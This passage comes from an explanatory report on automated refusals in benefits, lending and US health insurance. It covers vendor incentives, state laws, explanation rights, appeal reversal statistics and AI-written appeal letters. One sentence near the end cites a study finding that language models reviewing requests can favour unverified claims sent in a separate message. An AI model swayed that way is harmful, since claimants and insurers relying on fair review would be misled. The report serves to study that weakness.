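Vendors earn money from refusals. Under the CMS guide, the calculation starts with what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area and subtracts the share it would have refused anyway. The vendor receives 25% of the remainder, though Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) quotes EFF's earlier figure of up to 20%. If Medicare usually spends $1,000 on a treatment and used to refuse 10% of bills for it, the vendor earns $225 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The worst possible quality score, which reflects accuracy and speed, reduces the $225 by only 10%.

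CMS replies that other terms discourage wrong refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a vendor loses its payment if a later request or an appeal overturns the refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, and the vendor pays for each new review. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a vendor for poor performance.

These terms should deter a vendor from refusing a request that the doctor will pursue. They are a weaker deterrent when the doctor gives up, because then only an audit is likely to expose the mistake. A formal appeal becomes available only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay, so someone who can't risk the bill may never get to appeal.

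The agency defends WISeR more broadly by saying that it applies existing coverage rules, excludes emergencies and protects patients from procedures that could hurt them, such as knee surgery that will not help their arthritis. That is a good reason to check such requests before treatment, but a much weaker reason to pay the reviewer's employer for each refusal, since Medicare pays its regular contractors the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

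CMS is also exempting some doctors from the checks. To qualify, a doctor needs at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90%. Vendors can set a lower rate, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* sets it at 80%. The vendor may then ask for at most ten patient records a year to see whether the doctor still complies. The exemption is sensible because a doctor whose requests nearly always meet the rules probably needs little checking.

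The programme was still running in November 2026, but its future was uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled. Hanson notes that the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December.

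### Laws on who may refuse treatment

Several states require health insurers to follow versions of the one-sided rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists California's SB 1120 among the older laws that call for individual assessments led by clinicians. Arizona requires medical directors to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement, which makes a token signature harder to defend. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to deny, delay or modify care solely because of an algorithm's output, so they also address harm from delays, which a rule about refusals alone would miss.

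The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets insurers use AI to speed up approvals. However, a licensed clinician or other regulated professional must review and approve any refusal based even partly on medical necessity. That person must be competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues, so a dermatologist probably could not approve a refusal of heart surgery. The software must also account for the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and must not rely only on group data.

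The act's preamble makes the familiar argument about empathy and context, saying that AI cannot fully comprehend human experiences such as grief, fear and hope. But its rules require clinical competence and do not mention compassion. This is probably wise, since a regulator can check a clinician's licence and specialty far more easily than their compassion.

State laws like these do not protect everyone, because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules for employer health plans. In *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, Monahan (2026) reviews a proposal by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva to regulate the software instead. Companies would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards, whichever insurer used it. Oliva accepts that courts might still find a conflict with ERISA. She argues that the rules would then still cover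 most other plans, and that the main gap would be plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

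## Notice and reasons that make an appeal possible

Even a careful check before a decision takes effect will miss some mistakes, and after that it is mostly up to the affected person to point them out. She can't appeal a decision she hasn't heard about, and if she doesn't know the reason for it, she has to guess what to argue. Her chances therefore depend heavily on what the organisation that made the decision tells her.

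### Two letters about a stopped benefit

The invented claimant gets home from hospital on 13 March and opens the letter about her disability benefit. Suppose it contains only this:

> Following a review, we have decided that you no longer meet the conditions for your benefit. We made this decision in line with our policies. Please contact us if you have any questions.

She might reasonably assume that the agency thinks her health has improved. She could then spend weeks collecting medical evidence of her disability, which nobody has questioned. The agency could have sent her this letter instead:

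| What the agency writes | What it lets her do |
|---|---|
| We stopped your disability benefit on 11 March. You will not receive the payment due on 18 March. | Recognise that there is a decision to appeal, and warn her landlord before the rent is late. |
| Our computer system made this decision. No member of staff looked at your case first. | Ask for human intervention, which UK law guarantees only for solely automated decisions. |
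| We recorded that you missed an interview on 3 March and did not answer our letter of 4 March. | Check the facts. Both entries are true, so she need not waste her appeal disputing them. |
| From these two facts, the system concluded that you were refusing to cooperate. It had no information about why you missed the interview. | See which step went wrong, and that nobody has considered her illness. |
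| We will restore your benefit if you had a good reason, such as a hospital stay. A discharge letter is enough proof. | Send a document that she already has. |
| You can appeal by telephone, post or online until 13 April. Someone else can appeal for you. If illness makes you late, tell us. | Meet the deadline, or ask her sister to appeal if she is still too weak. |

The line about the discharge letter probably helps her most, because she can act on it the same day. Without it, she might send an account of how badly she needs the money, which would not show she had a good reason for missing the interview.

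Even a good letter has to reach her. The agency's first letter did not reach her on the ward, but a text message or a telephone call might have.

### Proving a mistake or improving the application

A lender that tells a rejected applicant to earn more and reapply is offering her recourse, which assumes that the refusal was right. If the refusal was due to a typing error, she could needlessly spend months looking for a better job. But if the lender tells her that it recorded her income as zero, and she earns £2,400 a month, she can send a payslip to show that the refusal was wrong.

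Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke its decision. They add that the person's and the organisation's interests often diverge when someone contests a decision. A lender usually loses nothing by explaining how to qualify next time, but it may prefer that an applicant never discovers its mistake.

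Much of the research on explaining automated decisions concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have produced a different result, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". They are easy to produce and understand, but Huang and Grote find that these explanations do not reliably help people contest decisions.

In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high for her income. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below, say, 40%, and she knows that hers is 30%, she will realise that something is wrong. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would start saving. They conclude that it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show her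 its record and ask whether it is correct.

Discrimination is harder to detect this way. A hiring program might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but interview her if she were a white man. Only a test that changes both characteristics together would reveal this. Testing every combination requires three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even with one alternative for each. An employer that chooses which explanations to give could leave out the damaging ones.

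Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to ask the system a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker's help. The case worker matters because people often don't know which facts about themselves are relevant. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also needed to connect his score with his condition and show that the condition did not affect his work. His past job reports could help show this.

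### What would justify a reversal

Information that gets a reviewer to reopen a case may not be enough to change the result. Huang and Grote ask only that it show a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They begin by separating three decisions that a lender could make about an applicant, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse:

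- d\* = y, where y is 1 if she would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. This is the decision the lender would make if it knew the future.
- d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0. Here x is the true information about her on the points the lender considers, p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with that information, and τ is the lender's cut-off.
- d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise 0. This is the actual decision, which uses the lender's estimate p̂ and its possibly mistaken records x̃.

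A lender's decision about an applicant, d̂(x̃), is normatively contestable if it differs from the correct decision, d\*. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x), the decision that accurate information on the same points would have justified.

Suppose again that 80 of every 100 people with a file like the invented claimant's ignored the letter, and that the agency stops payments when the chance of this exceeds 75%. Her file was accurate and the estimate was sound, so the decision was epistemically correct. It was still normatively wrong, because she had a good reason for not answering the letter.

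Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common kinds of explanation can't establish either sort of error by themselves. One such method, LIME, slightly alters a person's data many times and fits a simple formula to the system's responses. An applicant might learn from it that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems absurd. Even if she is right to suspect an error, that shows only that the system is wrong about somebody like her, and the refusal in her own case could still be right.

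Three kinds of evidence give an applicant better grounds for appeal, and the most straightforward is a false entry in the record. If a lender corrects an applicant's income and its model then approves her, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without questioning the model. She therefore needs to see the data and be able to try corrected values in the model.

She could also offer relevant evidence that the system never considered, like the claimant's discharge letter. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more evidence are at least as accurate on average. But they assume the decision-maker weighs the extra evidence perfectly, and no reviewer does. The model usually can't take such evidence as input, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters.

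Their remaining ground is that equally good models can disagree. A lender can usually train many models with about the same overall accuracy that reach different results for some applicants, partly because of arbitrary choices such as a random starting point. Suppose that 12 of 20 models would refuse an applicant and eight would approve her. Either the 12 or the eight are wrong about what her data justify, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

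That is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 40% applies to a model picked at random. If refusal is the correct result, the lender's model got it right, whatever the other eight models would have done.

All these grounds hold the organisation to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside objections to the standards themselves. A claimant who missed a deadline for reporting her hospital stay would need an exception, and the agency would have to tell her separately whether it grants exceptions.

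### Reasons without evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that reasons are of little use to people who can't check them. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still can't tell whether the organisation calculated it correctly or how it treated similar people. Stewart identifies five failures: no reasons, reasons but no evidence, evidence but nowhere to take it, an appeal body with no clear standards, and a successful appeal that nobody acts on.

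Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Plaintiffs who obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Success meant a judgment, injunction or regulator's finding in their favour, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among plaintiffs with evidence, those who received a detailed explanation did no better than those who received none.

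These figures almost certainly overstate the value of evidence. As Stewart acknowledges, plaintiffs with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The method adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart classed plaintiffs as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that already have a better case. Stewart also classified all the cases alone. Since government agencies and public interest groups pursued many of them, the results are a poor guide to what happens when one claimant writes to an appeals office.

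The proposed remedy is a right to test the system. Someone who receives an adverse decision could ask for access within 30 days, submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see how the results change. In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

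Huang and Grote would also let people question the system, and Freiesleben and colleagues would let them try a limited set of alternative values. This would work well for Maria but do little for the invented claimant. The claimant could change "did not attend" to "attended" and learn that attending would have saved her benefit, but that is only recourse again. No change she could make would show that her hospital stay mattered, because the file has no place to record it.

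### What organisations have to disclose

The draft ICO guidance would require UK organisations to provide something fairly close to the more useful letter, at least for solely automated decisions with significant effects. An organisation must explain how it reached the decision about this person and what the effect will be. Repeating its general privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should include which factors contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. When it gives the decision, the organisation must also explain how to contest it and ask for human intervention.

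Organisations must let people supply any missing information, but the guidance does not specifically tell organisations to list the evidence that would change the result. The ICO argues that clear explanations save organisations work, because people who don't understand a decision may challenge it unnecessarily.

The Colorado General Assembly requires organisations to notify people before using software that will materially influence a decision, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. Within 30 days after an adverse decision, the organisation must also describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and provide a simple way to request more information. That information includes the software's name and developer and the types, categories and sources of personal data.

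Telling people the category of data used in a decision can be much less useful than showing them the data. A lender could tell an applicant that it used "income information from a credit agency" without revealing that the agency had reported her income as zero. She would have to make a further request to see that figure. If a benefit payment stops immediately, a letter 30 days later may arrive after the rent is due.

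Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 would have gone further. According to the law firm Ogletree, employers would have had to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision "with specificity" and describe any human reviewer's role. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that general references to "internal policies" would not have counted as reasons, which would have ruled out the first letter. The department revised the draft in October.

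In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill also asks for records of what human reviewers considered. With such records, a claimant whose first appeal fails could see whether anyone had read her discharge letter.

In the EU, the leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

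The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Given the research described above, a firm might therefore satisfy the Court and still leave a customer unable to show that the refusal was wrong. Customers can reduce this risk by using their separate right under the GDPR to obtain a copy of their data, which would expose a false entry.

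### Trade secrets

Companies object that explanations could reveal trade secrets to competitors. The Court of Justice accepted that this can happen but rejected a general exemption. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

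Colorado's act lets the company decide first whether to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the person that it has withheld something. The person then knows to complain to the attorney general but has little idea what to complain about. The August draft rules would have limited the company's discretion. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that an employer unable to explain the principal reasons for a result would have broken the rules, so it could not have used software whose supplier refused to provide those reasons.

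The objection that disclosure exposes a model has little force against the most useful parts of a notice. Telling an applicant "We recorded your income as zero" reveals nothing about how the model works, and she already knows her own income. The objection is stronger against letting people test the system, because with enough queries someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote accept that the number of queries must therefore be limited. Such a limit could prevent an applicant from discovering a mistake.

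### Fraud and gaming

Disclosure can also help people cheat. If an agency announces that it investigates anyone who reports rent above £900 a month, some claimants will report £899. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to exploit such knowledge, so disclosure could increase inequality.

The danger of disclosing reasons depends on whether people can change the result without changing the facts, and on whether the organisation can check. A borrower who learns that her debts are too high and pays them off is a safer customer. A benefit claimant could forge a discharge letter, but the agency can call the hospital. A threshold for starting an investigation, however, works only while claimants don't know it.

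Stewart replies that a limit of 50 queries would make it hard to map a system's boundaries, and that civil rights groups have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite similar worries. The comparison is weak because the trained testers do not want the flat, whereas a rejected applicant has a lot to gain from finding answers that work. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives. Organisations could also cheat by making their software behave better during tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

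Colorado's act does not require disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. A broad exemption like this is risky because people accused of fraud especially need to be told the reasons. Many of the people Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly accused could have cleared themselves if they had known about the accusation in time.

An agency can usually tell a claimant what it found without revealing why it chose to investigate her. If it accuses her of hiding a second job, she needs to know the employer's name and the dates of employment to show that the job belongs to someone else with the same name.

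## Who appeals and how many errors appeals correct

A clear letter makes an appeal possible, but most refusals still go unchallenged. How much that matters depends on how many of them were wrong, which is hard to find out. The best figures come from US health insurance, because federal rules require many insurers to report what they refuse and later reverse.

Both people and software contribute to these refusals. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% said they used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims. The published counts don't separate the refusals that software influenced from the rest, so they are good evidence about appeals in general but only indirect evidence about automated decisions.

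### What a reversal rate can prove

The most complete counts cover the private Medicare Advantage plans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, insurers refused 4.1 million requests wholly or partly that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, which is the appeal rate. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that came back to them, at least in part. As a share of all refusals, appeals therefore reversed

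0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or about 9.3%.

That is roughly 380,000 refusals, and it leaves 3.7 million standing.

The 80.7% covers only the refusals that somebody appealed, so it does not mean that four in five of all refusals were wrong. The other 88.5% of refusals were not appealed, and nobody knows how they would have fared. If everyone had appealed, the share of refusals reversed could have been anywhere from 9.3%, if all the additional appeals had failed, to 97.8% (9.3% + 88.5%), if all of them had succeeded.

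The range narrows if we assume that people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. Those who didn't appeal would then have done no better than those who did, which lowers the upper limit to 80.7%. The assumption seems reasonable for a doctor's office deciding which refusals are worth the effort, but less so for patients, since the sickest may have the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal.

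A reversal doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Insurers may also reverse refusals for tactical reasons. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own refusal faces an outside review, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). If few patients appeal, an insurer might find it cheapest to refuse freely and reverse whenever anyone objects.

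Reversal rates also vary widely between insurers. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals and Kaiser 51.0%. Traditional Medicare reversed only 28.7% of refusals at the first level of appeal in 2022. A low rate alone doesn't show whether the first decisions were careful or the reviewers were unsympathetic.

### Why the 2025 figures look lower

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% on the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own policies.

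The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage's appeal overturn rate from 80.7% to 67% may not be real. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers. It may also combine internal and external appeals, because the government didn't clarify how to count them until early 2026.

KFF also had to average the percentages by membership, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have a million members each, and one reverses 90% of 9,000 appeals while the other reverses 40% of 1,000. Weighted by membership, the average reversal rate is 65%, but 85% of the appeals succeeded. Differences in appeal rates could distort the real average too, since Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of refusals in 2024, compared with 19.9% at CVS.

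Without counts, nobody can repeat the 9.3% calculation for 2025 either. A proposed federal rule would make insurers publish them.

### Different treatments, different odds

In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general published two reports on care after a hospital stay, based on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers decided in June 2024. The first four columns below come from KFF's summary, and the last two use the same calculation as above.

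| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed on appeal | Possible share if everyone appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13–77% |

Appeals over refused nursing facility requests almost always succeeded, but so few people appealed that appeals reversed only about one refusal in six. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, had handled half of nursing facility requests, and that insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports a rate of 99.7% for UnitedHealth as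 a whole.

It is hard to think of a good reason why appeals would almost always overturn first decisions, though missing paperwork could account for some of the reversals. AHIP, the insurers' trade body, rejects the reports as flawed, and Connole quotes its complaint that they ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of this kind of care. Such variation is a reason to check requests, but it doesn't explain why insurers so rarely uphold their first decisions on appeal.

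### What a random audit adds

Auditors can avoid the problem of who appeals by choosing the cases themselves. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts, and physicians where necessary, read the files.

An estimated 13% of the refusals met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid. This is far below 80.7%, but it still amounts to about 1,600 people in that single week. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare has no such limit.

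Within three months, the insurers had reversed wrong refusals equal to 3% of all refusals, mostly because someone appealed. They therefore corrected about three of every 13 wrong refusals. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong refusal that anyone appealed, which suggests that the problem was too few appeals rather than poor reviews. But 3% of the 250 refusals sampled is only a handful of cases.

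The audit also gives a rough idea of how many reversals correct mistakes. KFF's counts for 2019 imply that appeals reversed at least 6% of refusals that year, twice the audit's 3%. If the audited insurers were typical, perhaps half of all reversals overturned refusals that the auditors would not have called wrong. New documents may have changed the decision in those cases, or the insurers may have preferred to give in.

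### How appeals can add errors

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq warns that individual appeals could increase the total number of errors. He prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His example is a school system that predicts exam grades by computer. If the parents who object are mostly wealthy and their children's low grades were correct, fallible reviewers will sometimes raise those grades anyway.

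For example, suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% (10 people) appeal, and reviewers reverse 80% of those refusals, which corrects eight errors. Of the 900 rightly refused, only 5% (45 people) appeal, and reviewers wrongly reverse 20% of those refusals, which adds nine errors. The appeals therefore raise the total number of errors from 100 to 101.

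The people who took part in this process would probably think it was working. Reviewers reversed 17 of 55 refusals, a respectable 31%, and anyone who assumed every reversal was correct would count 17 corrected mistakes.

In general, appeals reduce the number of errors only if

W × a × v > R × b × u,

where W and R are the numbers of wrong and right refusals, a and b are the shares of each group that appeal, and v and u are the shares of those appeals that succeed. Right refusals usually outnumber wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistakes among them can outweigh the corrections. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

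| Change to the example | Errors before | Corrected | Added | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 8 | 9 | 101 |
| Reviewers wrongly reverse 10%, not 20% | 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 96.5 |
| 20% of the wrongly refused appeal, not 10% | 100 | 16 | 9 | 93 |
| Both groups appeal twice as often | 100 | 16 | 18 | 102 |
| Everyone appeals | 100 | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| 200 refusals are wrong, not 100 | 200 | 16 | 8 | 192 |

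Encouraging everyone to appeal makes things worse here, because these reviewers do more harm than good on a typical case. Appeals help if people who were wrongly refused are much more likely to appeal than those who were rightly refused, or if reviewers seldom grant an appeal that should fail. With the other rates unchanged, they also help if more than one in nine of the original refusals was wrong.

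Michigan's MIDAS was far beyond that point. Roughly 85% of its automated fraud findings were false, according to Huq, which is somewhat lower than the audit figure given earlier. At the rates in the example, appeals would correct 68 errors and add 1.5 for every 1,000 findings. That ratio is excellent, but more than 780 people would still be wrongly accused, so appeals would be no substitute for switching the system off.

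Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. The invented benefits agency put the harm of a wrongful stop at £5,000 and the cost of a wrongful reversal at £2,000. On those figures, the eight corrections are worth £40,000 and the nine new mistakes cost £18,000, so the appeals are worthwhile even though they increased the number of errors. Huq's objection is stronger for exam grades, because a student with an inflated grade may take a university place from another applicant.

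He also objects that nobody appeals against a grade that is too high, which better reviewers wouldn't change. If the software favoured wealthy schools, appeals wouldn't correct their pupils' inflated grades, and the same families could still challenge the low ones.

### Who appeals and who gives up

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of this group appealed.

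That is far more than the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage (11.5%) or for Marketplace claims (below 1%), according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board*. The rates differ partly because insurers count every small bill they refuse, including ones the patient never notices, while people answering a survey are likely to remember the refusals they fought.

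The Commonwealth Fund reports that many of those who did not appeal believed it would make no difference. Many also doubted they had the right to appeal or were confused about whom to contact. Others were busy or afraid. Oscar, a man in his thirties in one of the fund's focus groups, worried about his credit record, so he paid for the laboratory tests his insurer had refused to cover. Some participants said their doctors' offices had threatened to send overdue bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal.

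Of the people who challenged a refusal of prior authorisation, 30% got the care approved and a quarter got approval for something different. Nearly 80% of those who had received an answer waited at least two weeks for it.

Miranda Yaver, a health policy scholar, surveyed 1,340 adults and conducted 110 interviews for *Rationing by Inconvenience*. She found that less affluent people and people who underestimated how often appeals succeed were significantly less likely to appeal. Black patients on Medicaid and people in worse health were less likely to win when they did appeal. Sicker people may ask for more contested treatments or have less strength to assemble the evidence, so these results alone do not prove that reviewers are biased.

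A study of more than 51,000 refused claims for preventive care suggests a similar pattern. Its lead author, Michal Horný, told ScienceBlog that people with higher incomes were more likely to get a refusal reversed.

Insurers also refuse poorer households' claims more often. In *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, they refused 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. Suppose appeals reverse 5% of the poorer group's refusals and 10% of the richer group's. The poorer group's refusal rate would then be 2.18 times the richer group's, up slightly from 2.07 times before appeals. If appeals reversed 30% and 60% instead, it would be about 3.6 times. Unequal access to appeals therefore has little effect on the gap while appeals are rare, but widens it much more once they become an important way of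 getting care.

Doctors often appeal on a patient's behalf, but *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost roughly half the revenue at stake. At that cost, an appeal makes financial sense only if it has a better than even chance of succeeding, so a clinic could reasonably abandon many claims that it ought to win.

### Making appeals easier to use

A simple filing process would help people who don't know where to start. The invented claimant should be able to appeal by phoning the number on the letter and saying that she was in hospital, without naming a legal ground or finding the right form. Simple filing would not help people who think appealing is pointless. Given Yaver's finding, telling them how often appeals succeed might help, but an insurer would have to quote the rate for their kind of case. Telling someone with a Marketplace policy that 80% of Medicare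 Advantage appeals succeed would mislead them.

A person who knows the system can help more, because they can also improve the evidence. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 funded state programmes that explain patients' rights and take up their disputes. The Commonwealth Fund reports that these programmes recovered more than $18 million for patients in their first year, and that Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million in 2021. Patients might have won some of that money without help. Federal funding has ended, but 31 states and the District of Columbia still have programmes.

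Helpers can also discourage hopeless appeals. In the example of 1,000 refusals, this is why help is better than a general invitation to appeal. An adviser who reads the discharge letter and tells one caller to send it, then tells the next that she has no case, raises the appeal rate mainly among people who should appeal.

Another remedy is to keep paying a benefit until the appeal is over. The claimant can then pay her rent, and the agency no longer saves money by being slow. *Goldberg v. Kelly* had much the same effect for US welfare recipients, because it guaranteed them a hearing before their benefits ended.

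If payments continue during appeals, some people will collect money they aren't entitled to. Suppose the benefit is £150 a week and an appeal takes eight weeks. The agency pays £1,200 to each appellant who has no case, and prevents £5,000 of harm for each one who does. Continued payment is then worthwhile if more than about 19% of appellants were wrongly stopped. In the example, 10 of the 55 were, or 18%, so recovering even a little of the money from those who lose would make it worthwhile. But a claimant who fears owing the agency money may decline the payments, or not appeal at all, even when she is in the right. And if continued payment attracts many more appeals from people with no case, the share of appellants who were wrongly stopped falls, and the policy becomes less worthwhile.

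An agency that continued payments only for people who appealed before their payments stopped would have excluded the invented claimant, who was still on the ward on 11 March. It would have to restart her payments when she appealed and pay her what she had missed.

Continued payment during an appeal is also of limited use in health insurance. An insurer can keep paying for a nursing home stay that has already begun, but if it refuses to cover an operation, there are no payments to continue. For those patients, the nearest equivalent is a fast decision on the appeal.

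None of these measures helps people who never appeal. To help them, the organisation has to review refusals without a request. The 2022 audit prompted such reviews almost by accident, when some insurers found their own mistakes while preparing files for the inspector general. One insurer had refused a $108 physiotherapy bill because its software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, and it said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

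Reviewing every decision would be expensive, and with reviewers like those in the example it would double the errors. It is better to start with the kinds of decisions most often reversed. An insurer that reverses 95% of its appealed nursing facility refusals has good reason to reopen the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed, at least until it knows whether they differ from the appealed ones.

### Appeals that software writes and reads

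Software can now write the appeal. The company Claimable charges $50 for a letter with medical and legal arguments, and the non-profit Counterforce Health produces one for free. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Claimable restricts its software to a curated set of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals, which limits it to 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

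The company says that about three in four of its users get the refusal reversed. This doesn't show that its letters work better than others. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of appeals in 2024, regardless of who wrote them, and Claimable chooses which conditions to cover. A fair test would compare similar patients with and without the software.

In a Pennsylvania case, a patient named Reisen used the AI tool Counterforce Health to write an 11-page letter and won approval for her medication on her third appeal. But 97.5 WCOS's *Woman Uses AI To Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) reports that, according to her insurer, a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis and AI had no influence on the final decision. A single sentence pointing out the diagnosis might have worked as well.

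Writing quality is no longer much of an obstacle. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters for 45 physician-validated scenarios and scored above 97% on average. The letters lacked some administrative details, which the software would have to get from other records. The study did not test whether insurers would approve the requests, and *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) observes that some reviewers give such letters little attention.

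The larger benefit may be that more people appeal instead of giving up. Claimable's founder, Bokhari, said in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* that patients file fewer than a million appeals a year against 850 million refusals. A free letter might also reduce the advantage of people who write well.

But people with weak cases can get cheap letters too. If 60% of both groups in the earlier example appealed, reviewers would have to read 600 cases instead of 55, and total errors would rise from 100 to 160. An organisation facing that many appeals will be strongly tempted to let software read them.

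There are few public figures on how often insurers already use AI to help decide requests. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey in which 84% of 93 insurers used AI or machine learning, but that figure covers uses ranging from prior authorisation to managing chronic disease. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of such technology. A House committee approved the bill in July 2026, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

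Software that reads appeals also has weaknesses. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) reports that language models reviewing customers' requests can favour unverified claims that arrive in a separate message.

A more modest use is to sort appeals so that people review the most likely mistakes first. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* proposes models that would predict whether a refusal should be reversed, which could shorten the wait for patients with strong cases. Such a model would most likely be trained on past appeals, which come disproportionately from people with the money, health and confidence to appeal. It might therefore be least reliable for people who had only recently begun to appeal because of simpler filing and free letters.

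## How a reviewer reaches an independent view

A reviewer could decide an appeal in ten seconds by checking that the file supports the software's conclusion. The invented claimant's file does support it, because it contains only a missed interview and an unanswered letter. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to work out for herself what happened, and her chances of doing so depend partly on the order in which she looks at the material.

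### One appeal from start to finish

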